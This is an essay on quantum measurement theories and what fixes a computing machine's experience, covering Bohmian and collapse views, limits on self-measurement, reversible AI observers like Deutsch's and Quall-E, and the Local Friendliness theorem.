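According to Gao, most defenders of Bohm's theory now hold that particles alone fix experience. Brown and Wallace think a functionalist can't accept this. The particles go through the steps of a computation because they follow a packet that goes through the same steps. A packet without particles also goes through the steps of a computation. A functionalist should therefore find a machine that is aware of 1 in one packet and a machine that is aware of 0 in the other, wherever the particles are. Bohm's theory would then contain all of Everett's observers, and the particles would not change their number.

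Lewis replies that every solution to the measurement problem requires us to give up some familiar idea, and for Bohm's theory that idea is functionalism. This is consistent, but anyone who accepts it loses the main argument that memory fixes experience, because that argument relied on functionalism. Bohm's theory gives the machine one actual memory, but a defender who rejects functionalism needs another reason to think this memory fixes what the machine experiences.

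Defenders of Bohm's theory might restrict functionalism instead of rejecting it. Neurons and chips are both made of particles, and perhaps the material is irrelevant only as long as it is matter in space. This would fit Lazarovici's view that the theory is about particles and that the wave function mainly serves to determine how they move. On this view, an empty packet is more like part of a law than like a computer.

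But an empty packet can still affect the particles if somebody recombines the packets, and its structure includes how the machine would have responded to different inputs. It is not obvious why such a structure would need particles to count as a machine. An Everettian will say that matter is nothing more than patterns of this kind in the wave function. So the disagreement is partly about what the wave function is, and functionalism alone can't settle it.

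Gao also thinks that particle positions don't identify a result. Wave packets have tails that spread through all of space, so the particles of two machines could have the same positions while one set belongs to the "up" packet and the other to the "down" packet. Lewis answers that a particle doesn't belong to a packet, and that its position relative to the rest of the apparatus is the result. Lazarovici makes the same point about a pointer and adds that overlapping packets only mean the detector is imperfect and will very occasionally give the wrong reading. The machine's operation supports Lewis and Lazarovici, because if the charge is on the left of the memory cell, the particles in the next logic gate will move as they do for a 0.

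A last objection, from Gao, is that if experience supervenes on particle positions, an observer could in principle know the positions in her own brain more precisely than the wave function allows, and use this knowledge to send signals faster than light. Oldofredi replies that this would follow only in special cases, since an observer normally looks at a large pointer and learns nothing about the exact positions of its particles. Gao also infers what the observer knows from what her experience depends on. If a machine's experience depends only on whether its charge is on the left or the right, that experience gives the machine no more precise information than the bit itself.

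### Components that survive a collapse

In the collapse theory that Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber published in 1986, each particle jumps at random about once every 10¹⁶ seconds, or some 300 million years. The jump multiplies the wave function by a bell-shaped curve about 10⁻⁷ metres wide, centred on a random point where the particle was likely to be. A pointer contains roughly 10²³ particles, so one of them jumps about every 10⁻⁷ seconds. Because the particles are entangled, a single jump gives nearly all the weight to one position of the whole pointer.

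This works much less well for a computer's memory. In a cell that stores its bit in 100,000 electrons, one electron jumps about once in 3,000 years, and even that jump may not select a bit if the cell is narrower than the curve. A record in the silver-atom machine would collapse quickly only after it had affected a lot of other matter. According to French, Kent finds it still unclear, in a chapter on human perception, whether one family of collapse models is viable, because the calculations depend on questionable assumptions.

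Even a successful collapse leaves a small component of the wave function at the other positions, because the bell-shaped curve never reaches zero. Suppose two pointer positions are 10⁻⁶ metres apart, ten times the width of the curve. A jump centred on one position multiplies the amplitude of the other by about e⁻⁵⁰, which reduces its weight by a factor of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But the small component still contains a pointer, a register and a machine, arranged exactly as in a large one. Philosophers call this the structured tails problem. If organisation is enough for experience whatever the amplitude, as Chalmers's superposition principle implies, the small component also contains an observer.

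Gao suggests that a single observer's experience combines the contents of all the components, and that each component's weight determines how vivid its content is. With equal weights, the machine would be aware of 0 and 1 equally vividly. After a collapse, one content would be almost fully vivid and the other would fall below the threshold of awareness. Gao calls these ideas speculations. He can apply them to collapse theories because every collapse restores one record to a weight of nearly 1. In Everett's theory, where nothing restores the weights, every record would eventually become too faint to notice.

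The proposal is hard to reconcile with functionalism. The machine's program runs the same way in each component whatever its amplitude, so a machine with a weight of 10⁻⁴⁴ would still judge its experience to be vivid. Chalmers's argument about fading experience was meant to show that such a mismatch between judgement and experience is implausible. Gao can reply that the low-weight component contains no separate observer to make this judgement, only a faint part of one observer's mind. But then he would need to explain how two computations that can't exchange information belong to the same mind.

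He also argues that experience depends on the sign between the components. Suppose it didn't. The states

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2

would then come with the same experience, which would be neither an experience of 0 nor an experience of 1. A superposition of the two states, Gao says, would have this experience as well. But their sum, divided by √2, is just |0⟩, and a machine in that state is aware of 0.

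The contradiction depends on the assumption that superposing two states with the same experience always preserves that experience. Someone who thinks the sign is irrelevant can reject this assumption, because adding the two states cancels the |1⟩ terms and removes one of the records. Gao admits that he doesn't know what kind of experience the sign would determine and suggests that it may be one we have never had.

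Oldofredi explains that some collapse theories add a kind of matter to the wave function. Experience could then depend on that matter instead. In one version, the matter is a continuous density in space. The small component then corresponds to an extremely thin machine with the same shape as the dense one, so a functionalist still has the same problem. In another version, the matter consists of "flashes", one at a point in space and time for each jump. The small component would produce almost no flashes, so there would be no second machine. But the 100,000 electrons in a memory cell would produce only about one flash every 3,000 years. The flashes in an ordinary computer would therefore contain hardly any trace of its bits, and it is hard to see how they could fix the experience of a machine whose program runs on those bits.

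Gao's proposal avoids this problem by keeping the whole wave function as the basis of experience, but it needs a rule for dividing the wave function into components. The atoms of a machine that reads 0 may be arranged in a trillion slightly different ways, each with a weight of about 10⁻¹². If vividness depended on the weight of each arrangement, they might all fall below the threshold, and the machine would be aware of nothing. Gao therefore has to add up the weights of all the arrangements in which the machine reads 0. The memory configuration would still determine which parts of the wave function belong to the same experience, even though the whole wave function would determine how vivid that experience is.

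## How much of its own quantum state a machine can know or report

If a machine's experience depends on its whole wave function, as Gao suggests, the experience may have features that are not stored in the machine's bits, such as the relative sign between two branches. The machine can notice such a feature only through its memory, and several theorems limit how much of a quantum state its memory can record.

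### Copying and describing one qubit

Suppose a machine's experience depends on a single isolated qubit, and an engineer wants to back it up. To back up an ordinary bit, she needs a device that obeys two rules:

|0⟩|blank⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩

|1⟩|blank⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩

Linearity then determines what the device does to |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2:

|+⟩|blank⟩ → (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2

A device that copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ fails on |+⟩. A real copy would be |+⟩|+⟩, which contains the terms |0⟩|1⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩ as well as |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩|1⟩. The device produces only the last two terms, which leaves the two qubits entangled and the original no longer in |+⟩. A different device could copy |+⟩ and |−⟩, but it would fail on |0⟩ and |1⟩. According to the no-cloning theorem, no device can copy every quantum state. So the daily backup in Mitra's reset machine could save its bits but not an arbitrary quantum state of its atoms.

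The theorem applies to unknown states. If the engineer prepared the qubit in |+⟩ herself, she can write down the procedure and prepare as many more as she likes.

Describing an unknown qubit is just as hard. Two angles specify its state, and writing them down exactly would take infinitely many digits. But Holevo's bound limits n qubits to yielding at most n bits of information about the state somebody put them in. Suppose the engineer picks one of |0⟩, |1⟩, |+⟩ and |−⟩ at random, a choice worth two bits. Measuring whether the qubit is 0 or 1 gives a definite result for the first two states and a random one for the others, which yields half a bit on average. No method gives more than one bit. Repeating the measurement tells the machine nothing more about the original state, because a qubit that has given the result 0 is now in |0⟩.

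Fields (2018) concludes in *Quantum mechanics from five physical assumptions* that an observer can't recall a memory stored in a quantum state that nobody can copy. Observers therefore need memories reliable enough to count as classical. If a machine's experience is a quantum state, its memory can contain clues to that state or instructions for preparing it, but not the state itself.

### Measuring oneself from inside

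The limits described so far apply equally to a machine and to an outside observer. In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proved a further limit: no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the theory involves chance.

If a world consists of two bits, one of which is the machine's memory, the world has four possible states and the memory has two, so some different states of the world must go with the same memory. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) gives the general version of this counting argument. At least two different states of the whole always leave the observer in the same state, so the observer can't tell them apart.

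In quantum mechanics, one such pair is

(|↑⟩|0⟩ + |↓⟩|1⟩)/√2 and (|↑⟩|0⟩ − |↓⟩|1⟩)/√2

The register has the same reduced state for either sign of the superposition, with 0 and 1 at equal weight. If the machine's experience depended on the sign, as Gao argues it must, it could change without any change in the register. Breuer concludes that observers can't measure their own entanglement with an outside system. Breuer (1996), in *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements*, adds that a measuring apparatus can't determine whether the joint state of itself and its object contains interference terms. It may systematically misidentify a superposition as the decohered state.

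*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* points out that Breuer assumed, rather than derived, that the observer's own state is the reduced state. The assumption seems right for anything the register can do by itself. But someone who ties experience to the total state will say the machine can have an experience that its reduced state doesn't determine.

If a register is isolated and in |+⟩ or |−⟩, however, a Hadamard gate turns the sign into an ordinary bit. But if the register held a 0 or 1 instead, the gate would scramble it. According to *Quantum Measurement Problem and Systems Selfdescription in Operators Algebras Formalism*, observers can't observe superpositions of their own records because the measurement that would reveal the superposition isn't compatible with reading the record.

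*To the rescue of Copenhagen interpretation* (2018) argues that if one isolated observer saw blurred results, so would every isolated observer who measured an atom in a superposition, and that we can already rule this out. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, since nobody has ever questioned a person isolated enough for the test. A better reason to think the machine would not see blurred results is that, by linearity, it never writes an "undecided" record.

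### Descriptions that don't fit

A machine's memory is also too small to hold a full description of the machine. A general quantum state of twenty qubits has about a million complex amplitudes, and storing each to a modest precision of 32 bits would take about 34 million bits. Fields proves that observers can't represent the full state of their environment either, because they have less memory than the environment has possible states to record. Even if someone could clone that state, no observer could recognise the clone.

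Programmers have written programs that print their own complete text, so a machine can contain an exact description of its own program. But it can't have a different record for every state it might be in. *Information Systems Self-description* reports that many people see the incompleteness of self-description as the counterpart of Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system able to do arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The comparison can mislead by suggesting that a machine can't describe its own program exactly.

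In *Quantum observer and Kolmogorov complexity*, Grinbaum (2010) claims that observers can't calculate how much they could keep track of. He measures an observer's capacity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, and no general method computes this quantity. That doesn't rule out finding the figure for a particular observer, and Grinbaum wonders whether an experiment could do so. He suggests firing photons at a fullerene, a molecule of sixty carbon atoms. If the molecule counts as an observer, he expects a burst of heat after about ten photons, when its memory is full and any new record has to overwrite an old one.

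### Noticing that a memory has changed

An experimenter with complete control over an isolated machine could measure the machine and its atom together, which would usually alter the register. Baumann and Brukner (2023), in *Wigner's friend's memory and the no-signaling principle*, prove that giving the machine a second register that detects this change would sometimes allow signals faster than light.

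Their formulas give a simple example. Two atoms start in the state (|↑⟩|↓⟩ + |↓⟩|↑⟩)/√2. The machine measures the first along the vertical axis, and Bob, who is far away, measures the second. The experimenter then tests whether the machine and its atom are in

√0.9 |↑⟩|0⟩ + √0.1 |↓⟩|1⟩ or √0.1 |↑⟩|0⟩ − √0.9 |↓⟩|1⟩

Bob has two options:

- He measures up or down. His result then reveals what the register held before the test. A register that held 0 ends in the first state with probability 0.9 and in the second with probability 0.1, so it reads 1 afterwards with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The same goes for a register that held 1, and 18% of the records change.
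- He measures |+⟩ or |−⟩, here the sum and difference of "up" and "down". In the runs where he finds |+⟩, half the registers read 0 before the test and 74% do afterwards. In the runs where he finds |−⟩, the share falls from half to 26%. At least 24% of the records must have changed.

A machine that could count its altered records over many runs would learn which option Bob had chosen, however far away he was. Baumann and Brukner conclude that an observer can't be aware of such changes to its memory.

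The proof assumes that the machine has one record before the test and one after, and that there is a fact about whether they match. Quantum theory gives probabilities for the records at each time separately, but none for the change between them. An Everettian can say that both records exist at both times and that no fact determines which earlier record became which later one. Then there would be no changes for the counter to count, and the machine still couldn't notice anything.

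### Albert's automaton

David Albert's *On Quantum-Mechanical Automata* (1983) seems to point the other way. Albert claimed that a quantum automaton can accurately predict certain combinations of facts about itself that it could never predict about anything else. Yurov, in *The Gödelizing Quantum-Mechanical Automata*, sets out the mathematics, which looks like this for a single silver atom:

1. The atom starts in (|↑⟩ + |↓⟩)/√2. The machine measures it along the vertical axis and stores the result in a first register, which gives (|↑⟩|0⟩ + |↓⟩|1⟩)/√2.
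2. The atom and the first register now jointly have a property that neither has alone. A test of the sign between the two terms is certain to give "plus".
3. The machine carries out this test and stores the answer in a second register. Because the answer was certain, the test disturbs nothing, and the state becomes (|↑⟩|0⟩ + |↓⟩|1⟩)|plus⟩/√2.

The machine now has two accurate records. Anyone who checks the atom's spin will find it matches the first register, and anyone who repeats the sign test will get "plus". Yet the spin and the sign are incompatible properties, like the position and momentum of a particle.

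Now let a colleague try to obtain the same information. She measures the atom's spin and writes the result in her notebook, so that the state is

(|↑⟩|0⟩|"up"⟩ + |↓⟩|1⟩|"down"⟩)/√2

The sign test on the atom and the first register now gives "plus" only half the time, because her notebook contains a record that distinguishes the two terms. The machine avoids this because its own record of the spin is part of the system it tests, while her notebook is outside that system. She could include her notebook in the test, but then she would be measuring herself.

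The machine loses its advantage if it prints out the contents of its first register, because the printout has the same effect as the notebook. One stray photon that carries away the bit also has this effect. The machine can tell people "plus", but it can't also tell them the spin without making its "plus" unreliable. The two predictions come true together only if somebody tests the sign first, because a fresh record of the spin makes the sign random.

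*Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement* (1998) denies that the machine knows both facts. On this view, we can predict and measure the values of two incompatible properties, but we can't know both at once. One reason to agree is that the two registers describe different things. The record 0 is true of one branch, while "plus" is true of the sum of both. If we ignore the other branch so that the spin has a definite value, there is no sign left for the machine to know.

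Albert's result is consistent with Breuer's theorem, which rules out a machine distinguishing all of its states but allows it to be right about some. The sign test also leaves out the second register, so the machine hasn't measured its complete state. Yurov goes further and argues that the automaton can grasp a Gödel sentence that its formal system can't prove, and that human insight into such sentences therefore needs no new physics. But he simply assigns incompatible measurements to the sentence and the system, and admits the argument is far from rigorous.

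If the machine has learned something about the total state, it did so by writing a bit. Someone who thinks memory fixes experience will therefore count the recorded "plus" among the things that fix the machine's experience. Albert's automaton gives no reason to think the sign affected that experience before the second register recorded it.

### A quantum experience with a classical memory

D'Ariano and Faggin (2020), in *Hard Problem and Free Will*, accept that a quantum state can't pass intact into memory and make this the basis of a theory of consciousness. (Federico Faggin helped design the first commercial microprocessor.) Their theory has four main principles:

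1. Consciousness is a system's experience of its own information and of how it processes that information.
2. Nobody can share an experience with anyone else, even in principle.
3. A conscious system is in a pure state, because it has one definite experience at a time, not a probability distribution over several.
4. Experience consists of structured qualia, which are felt qualities such as redness or pain.

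The second principle makes the theory quantum. If someone can read information without disturbing it, she can keep reading until she has all of it and then make copies. If she can make copies, she can read those and leave the original alone. D'Ariano and Faggin cite a proof that classical information theory is the only theory in which all information can be read without disturbance. So if experience can't be shared, it can't be classical information. D'Ariano and Faggin choose quantum theory as the best-known alternative.

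Qualia can then combine as quantum states do. In one illustration, "up" and "down" are felt directions whose sum is "right" and whose difference is "left". An entangled state of a red up-arrow and a green down-arrow would be a new quale, not a yellow arrow pointing right.

Long-term memory is classical in this theory, and only a buffer lasting about a second is quantum. To remember an experience, the system measures its state and stores the result. To recall it, the system prepares a new state from the stored data. If the experience has d dimensions (2 for one qubit, 2ⁿ for n qubits) and the system can measure M copies of it, the best possible average fidelity is

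F = (M + 1)/(M + d)

Fidelity here is the probability that the recalled state would pass a test for being the original. With one copy, it is 2/3 for one qubit and about 0.002 for ten qubits. Reaching 0.9 for ten qubits would take about 9,200 copies. D'Ariano and Faggin suggest that paying attention to something means preparing its state again and again. But the no-cloning theorem prevents the system from copying the first state, so it must prepare each one from scratch. If classical instructions are enough to prepare the state, they already determine the experience.

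The theory includes no explicit statement about whether a classical computer is conscious. Under the theory, the computer's bits can't be its experience, since anyone can copy them. The chip's atoms have quantum states, but two entangled systems can't each have a separate consciousness under the theory, and a warm chip keeps becoming entangled with the air around it. The theory might allow some experience in the chip's particles, or in a larger system that includes the air, but the program wouldn't determine what that experience was like.

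A similar difficulty arises for brains. In the most favourable estimate by Hagan and colleagues, microtubules stay coherent for at most a tenth of a second, but the buffer needs about a second. D'Ariano and Faggin leave the question of which systems have the right states to neuroscience and related fields.

### Whether privacy needs quantum mechanics

The argument from privacy starts with the fact that we don't share experiences and adds the hypothesis that we never could. The fact has ordinary explanations. Nobody can read all of another person's neurons, and by Fields's argument about memory, an observer couldn't store a complete description of a system much larger than its memory. D'Ariano and Faggin even use a classical example to distinguish a definite state from an outsider's knowledge of it. A coin under someone's hand is definitely heads, though everyone else can only give heads and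 tails equal odds.

They would answer that anyone can lift the hand. But suppose someone reads every bit in a machine that is in pain. She then knows exactly which state it is in, and she isn't in pain herself. Being in a state is different from having a description of it, for bits as much as for qubits. So an experience could be private even if anyone could copy the information behind it.

D'Ariano and Faggin need this distinction too. In their theory, each step of a conscious process depends on classical inputs and ends in a random classical outcome, which they identify with free will. An outsider who knew the starting state, the operations, the inputs and the outcomes could calculate the present state exactly. So if experience is still private, it can't be because nobody else could have the information.

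*Inner privacy of conscious experiences and quantum information* (2020) identifies consciousness with the unobservable quantum information in the brain and uses Holevo's bound to explain why we can't put experiences into words. *Quantum information theoretic approach to the mind-brain problem* (2020) gives the example of explaining pain as the feeling we have when we hit a finger with a hammer, which describes the circumstances and leaves the other person to supply the feeling. This is a good account of how people talk about pain, but Holevo's bound doesn't explain why they have to talk about it this way. The bound limits how many bits one copy of a state can yield. With enough identical copies, physicists can work out the whole state to any accuracy they like and send the description to someone who has never felt pain, but reading it probably wouldn't show that person what pain is like.

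One test D'Ariano and Faggin propose is to look for experiences that exclude each other as incompatible measurements do. They mention Magic Eye pictures, in which the same hidden shape looks concave or convex depending on how the viewer's eyes converge. But a two-position switch can't be in both positions at once either, so a convincing test would need statistics that no classical mechanism can produce. Another proposed test is to look for correlations that violate the limits on local classical mechanisms, but measurements 3 centimetres apart would have to take place within a tenth of a nanosecond of each other.

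### Experience beyond report

None of the theorems implies that an experience must be reportable. Breuer's theorem concerns which states an observer can distinguish, and a difference in state could change how things feel without changing any record.

D'Ariano and Faggin argue that people experience more than they can report. They cite estimates that about 10¹⁰ bits per second reach the retina, 6 million leave it and 10,000 arrive at an early stage of the visual cortex, while conscious awareness involves 100 or fewer. After looking at a new scene for one second, people can answer only about a dozen yes-or-no questions better than chance. They hold that the experience was much richer than those answers, because it was quantum and only the memory of it was classical.

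The experience may have been richer, but the figures don't show that it was quantum. A classical buffer that received 10,000 bits and lost most of them within a second would explain the same results.

The feeling that we saw more than we can say is no better as evidence. When someone mentions that feeling, their report comes from the brain's records like any other. D'Ariano and Faggin think a laptop could simulate a conscious process of about a dozen qubits. With a random number generator in place of free will, it would produce the same reports with the same probabilities, including "there was more than I can describe". If the laptop doesn't have the experience under their theory, those words aren't evidence of the experience in the original process either. D'Ariano and Faggin say that experience has real effects through free will, but these effects follow the ordinary quantum probabilities,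 so nobody could tell from them that experience was involved.

Reports also can't establish that memory alone fixes experience, because a machine would print the same words whether its experience depended only on its bits or also on a sign it could never detect. Defenders of that view therefore still have to rely on Chalmers's plausibility argument.

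## Reversible observers on quantum computers

A machine can't determine from its own records whether it is in a superposition, but an outside observer with complete control over it could. In 1961, the physicist Eugene Wigner described a similar situation, in which a friend measures an atom inside a sealed laboratory and gets a result. Wigner, waiting outside, applies the Schrödinger equation to the whole laboratory and gets a superposition of both results. He found this absurd because it implied that his friend was in "suspended animation" until somebody asked what the friend had seen. He concluded that the equation must fail for conscious beings, since otherwise he would have to deny that his friend had impressions like his own.

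Nobody can isolate a person well enough to test this. A program on a quantum computer is a better candidate, because the computer keeps its memory isolated and can run its gates backwards. Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022), in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, trace the idea to a 1985 paper by David Deutsch, in which an artificial intelligence observes a quantum system and an experimenter then probes the two together.

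### Undoing a measurement

Suppose the atom starts in the state |+⟩ = (|↑⟩ + |↓⟩)/√2. A vertical measurement would give up or down with equal probability, but a horizontal measurement is certain to give "right". Deutsch's experiment then goes as follows:

1. The machine measures the atom vertically and stores the result, which gives (|↑⟩|0⟩ + |↓⟩|1⟩)/√2.
2. It writes a note that it saw one definite result, without adding which. The note is the same in both terms, so the state is (|↑⟩|0⟩ + |↓⟩|1⟩)|yes⟩/√2.
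3. The experimenter keeps the note and runs the measurement backwards, which gives |+⟩|blank⟩|yes⟩.
4. She measures the atom horizontally.

If the Schrödinger equation holds throughout, the atom is back in |+⟩ and the experimenter always finds "right". If the wave function collapsed when the machine observed the atom, only one of the two terms was left after step 1. Undoing the measurement then leaves the atom in |↑⟩ or |↓⟩, either of which gives "right" half the time. Under collapse, the probability of getting "right" in all of twenty runs is about one in a million.

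The note must not reveal the result. Like a printout from Albert's automaton, a note reading "up" or "down" would preserve a record of the result, so the experimenter would find "right" half the time whether or not there was a collapse.

Twenty "right" results would be evidence against collapse when the machine observes, but they wouldn't favour Everett's theory over Bohm's, in which the wave function doesn't collapse either. They also wouldn't rule out the rare random jumps proposed by Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, because, as Wiseman and colleagues point out, a quantum computer could correct those jumps like any other occasional error.

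The note is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Albert's machine writes the same "yes" in the bare theory even when it has no definite result. Wiseman and colleagues don't consider such a message useful. They would trust the machine to have looked at the atom, as physicists trust one another's reports, and repeat the experiment with other machines in case one was unreliable.

### What the machine would have experienced

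Evans asks this question in the title of a paper, *What is it like to be unitarily reversed?* (A unitary change is one that the Schrödinger equation allows, and every such change has a reverse.) The answers already differ for the moment between steps 2 and 3.

If the memory configuration fixes experience, there is an experience of 0 and an experience of 1. Chalmers's repaired principle supports this only if something outside the computation has recorded the bit. In a sealed machine, the atom has recorded it, although air and light have not. As long as nothing interacts with the atom, the two terms evolve separately, whatever the machine computes. A machine that copies its result into several registers also has enough records to single out 0 and 1 from the other ways of writing the sum. There are then two subjects until step 3, when the machine interacts with the atom again.

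The answer is the same if the branch state, which includes the machine's atoms, fixes experience. Under Gao's proposal, the total state fixes experience, and a single observer is aware of both results equally vividly. Many defenders of Bohm's theory hold that particle positions fix experience. If so, the machine experiences either 0 or 1 and then loses its record of that experience.

Unlike a reset of Mitra's machine, the reversal leaves no trace of the result anywhere, so the two branches have merged after step 3. A machine that reads its own note afterwards can't sensibly wonder which result it saw, unless something besides the wave function, such as the particles in Bohm's theory, determined the result.

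During the reversal, the memory passes through its earlier configurations in reverse order. If each configuration fixes an experience by itself, the machine has the same experiences again. Each experience still includes memories of what came before it in the normal order, so time would not seem to run backwards. If experience requires a running program, it is less clear what the machine experiences, because the reversed machine follows the inverse of every rule in its program. A functionalist could say that this is a different computation, with a different experience or none.

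Wiseman and colleagues discuss the machine's consent. It might object to losing a second of its life. It might also fear that the reversal would be unpleasant, or that it would destroy the observer who saw the result and create a new one. They would look for a willing participant, ask an ethics committee and perhaps let the machine withdraw from any run. The experimenter's results would be the same whichever of these fears was justified.

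### Whether experience needs a permanent record

In a 2014 talk, *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson speculated that running the right program may not be enough for consciousness. A conscious being might also have to take part in the arrow of time by leaving records in its environment that nobody can undo. Brains do this constantly by giving off heat and disturbing the air. A machine that an experimenter can run backwards leaves no such records, so on this view it would experience nothing between steps 1 and 3, and the question of what fixes its experience during that time would not arise.

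This condition would explain why experience is associated with decohered branches without tying it to the detailed state of any atom. But it conflicts with functionalism. If information leaks from the sealed machine a little at a time until the two branches have fully decohered, the machine computes and reports the same things at every stage. Yet under this condition, its experience must fade in or switch on at some point. Anyone who finds Chalmers's argument about silicon neurons persuasive will find this implausible too.

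It is also unclear when a record counts as permanent. If it must never be erased, then whether the machine is having an experience now depends on what the experimenter does a second later. If it only has to be hard to erase, then whether the machine is having an experience depends on how good her equipment is. A defender could say that light escaping into an expanding universe can never be recovered, so permanence depends on physics rather than engineering. But then a person in a room with perfectly reflecting walls would have no experiences. Wigner's friend is in that situation, and Wigner thought it unnatural to deny the friend's consciousness.

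The note leaves the machine and can last forever, so it is a permanent record that the machine observed something. Aaronson's condition therefore has to require that the record contain what the machine experienced, and specify how much of it.

### The Local Friendliness theorem

Deutsch's experiment compares the predictions of different quantum theories. In 2020 Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues published a theorem that starts from general assumptions instead and concerns whether a result was ever a fact if somebody later undoes it. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) ranks the theorem with Bell's for rigour because it is precise, independent of any particular theory and in principle testable.

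The simplest version has three participants. Charlie, the friend, is inside Alice's laboratory, and Bob is far away. Charlie and Bob each receive one qubit of the entangled pair (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Charlie measures his qubit and gets a result c. Alice then chooses at random whether to ask Charlie for his result and record it as her own result a, or to undo his measurement and measure the qubit herself in a different direction. Bob chooses at random between two measurements and gets a result b.

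The theorem rests on two assumptions, which together make up Local Friendliness:

- Absoluteness of Observed Events: an observed result is a single fact, not a fact relative to some observer or branch. Charlie's c therefore has one value in every run, even if Alice erases it.
- Local Agency: a random choice isn't correlated with relevant events outside its future light cone, meaning events that no signal from the choice could reach at the speed of light or slower.

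Now set the participants four targets.

| Alice | Bob | Target | Success rate in quantum mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|
| asks Charlie | first measurement | a and b differ | 85.4% |
| asks Charlie | second measurement | a and b match | 85.4% |
| undoes and measures | first measurement | a and b differ | 85.4% |
| undoes and measures | second measurement | a and b differ | 85.4% |

Suppose they always succeeded. In the runs where Alice undoes the measurement, her choice can't affect how Bob's result relates to c, so b still differs from c if Bob makes his first measurement and matches it if he makes his second. In the first case, a and c both differ from b, so they are equal. In the second case, a differs from b and b equals c, so a differs from c. Whether Alice's result equals Charlie's would then depend on Bob's choice, which would violate Local Agency.

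The same reasoning covers imperfect success, with failure rates f₁ to f₄ in the order of the table. In the runs where Alice undoes the measurement, a equals c with probability at least 1 − f₁ − f₃ and differs from c with probability at least 1 − f₂ − f₄. The probabilities of these two outcomes add up to 1, so the failure rates must add up to at least 1, and the average success rate can't exceed 75%.

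Quantum mechanics exceeds this limit because undoing Charlie's measurement restores the original entangled pair. The calculation for those runs does not require a value of c, and the theorem shows that adding one requires giving up an assumption.

Physicists usually write the limit as S ≤ 0, where

S = −⟨A₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₁B₂⟩ − ⟨A₂B₁⟩ − ⟨A₂B₂⟩ − 2

Here ⟨A₁B₁⟩ is the average product of the two results, each written as +1 or −1, when Alice asks Charlie and Bob makes his first measurement. The other averages are defined in the same way. S is eight times the amount by which the average success rate exceeds 0.75, and its largest value in quantum mechanics is 2√2 − 2, or about 0.828.

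Bell's theorem leads to the same inequality, but it needs a further assumption, for example that measurements nobody performs have predetermined results. The argument above only assumes that c, which Charlie observed, has a value. With three measurements to choose from on each side, the two arguments give different inequalities. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) explains that some correlations then violate Bell's assumptions but remain compatible with Local Friendliness.

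Bong and colleagues also ran an experiment whose results exceeded the limit, but the path of a single photon served as Charlie. Anyone who doubts that a photon's path observes anything can still keep both assumptions.

### Six assumptions about thoughts

To make the friend harder to dismiss, Wiseman and colleagues replace the photon with Quall-E, an imaginary artificial intelligence running on a quantum computer. They also replace the assumption about observed events with three assumptions about thoughts. They prove that the following six claims can't all be true, and for each claim they name an approach to quantum theory that clearly rejects it.

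| Assumption | Claim | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Local Agency | as above | Bohm's theory |
| Physical Supervenience | every thought supervenes on physical events in a brain or processor, and so within a bounded region of space and time | Albert and Loewer's theory with one mind per observer |
| Ego Absolutism | my communicable thoughts are real without qualification | Everett and others who make facts relative |
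| Friendliness | if a system displays cognitive ability at least equal to mine, the thoughts it communicates are as real as mine | theories with random collapses |
| Human-Level Artificial Intelligence | such a system can run on a digital computer | Penrose |
| Universal Quantum Computing | very large and very fast quantum computers are possible | theories in which thinking causes collapse |

The assumptions about thoughts together replace the old assumption. Quall-E measures the qubit, thinks about the result and sends Alice a message. Friendliness is the assumption that this thought is as real as one of mine, and Ego Absolutism is the assumption that mine are real without qualification. Together they imply that Quall-E's thought has one value, c. Physical Supervenience implies that c has a place and time, so we can apply Local Agency to it. The 75% limit follows as before, and a large enough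 quantum computer would exceed it.

Aaronson's condition would violate one of these assumptions, depending on how he understands permanence. If Quall-E's thought counts as an experience only when the record lasts, the experience exists if Alice asks but not if she undoes the thought. Its existence then correlates with Alice's choice even though it isn't in that choice's future, which violates Local Agency. If a reversible record never supports an experience, Quall-E has none until Alice reads the message, which conflicts with Friendliness if we apply that assumption to experiences.

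The experiment is a long way off. To match human thinking, Wiseman and colleagues assume a program that performs 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. Their first rough estimate, which they treat as an upper bound, is that running one second of its thought reversibly would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ error-corrected qubits. At a gate speed that other researchers had calculated for superconducting hardware, the computation would take more than 500 years. They then look for improvements, but *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* still places the experiment "in the realm of science fiction" for the foreseeable future.

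### Thoughts that depend on distant qubits

Physical Supervenience is the assumption that matters most for the choice between memory and the total state. After Quall-E has observed its qubit, the state of everything involved is

(|0⟩|Q₀⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|Q₁⟩|1⟩)/√2

where |Q₀⟩ and |Q₁⟩ are states of Quall-E's processor and the last qubit is Bob's. Suppose Bob applies a gate that leaves |0⟩ alone and turns |1⟩ into −|1⟩. The plus sign in the total state becomes a minus. Quall-E's bits, weights and reduced state all stay the same, and so does anything Quall-E could report.

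If experience depends on the sign, as Gao argues, Bob has just changed Quall-E's experience. For a machine that thinks at human speed, the experiment requires him to be about 300,000 kilometres away, the distance light travels in a second. The thought then doesn't supervene on events in Quall-E's processor. A larger region could include Bob, but it would also contain his choice, so Local Agency would no longer apply to the thought. A thought that depended on the total state would breach Physical Supervenience despite being entirely physical, unlike Albert and Loewer's single mind, which breaches it because it isn't physical.

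Wiseman and colleagues consider a similar worry about externalism, the view that a thinker's surroundings help determine what a thought is. They reply that Quall-E's thought lasts about a second and that Quall-E can't interact with its surroundings during that time. This answers someone who thinks thoughts depend on continuing contact with the world, but not a defender of the total state, because isolation preserves the existing entanglement with Bob's qubit, which the experiment requires.

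*Beyond relationalism in quantum theory* (2023) offers a narrower assumption that covers only "exclusively internally determined" thoughts. A thought that depended on Bob's qubit would no longer contradict the assumption or be covered by the theorem.

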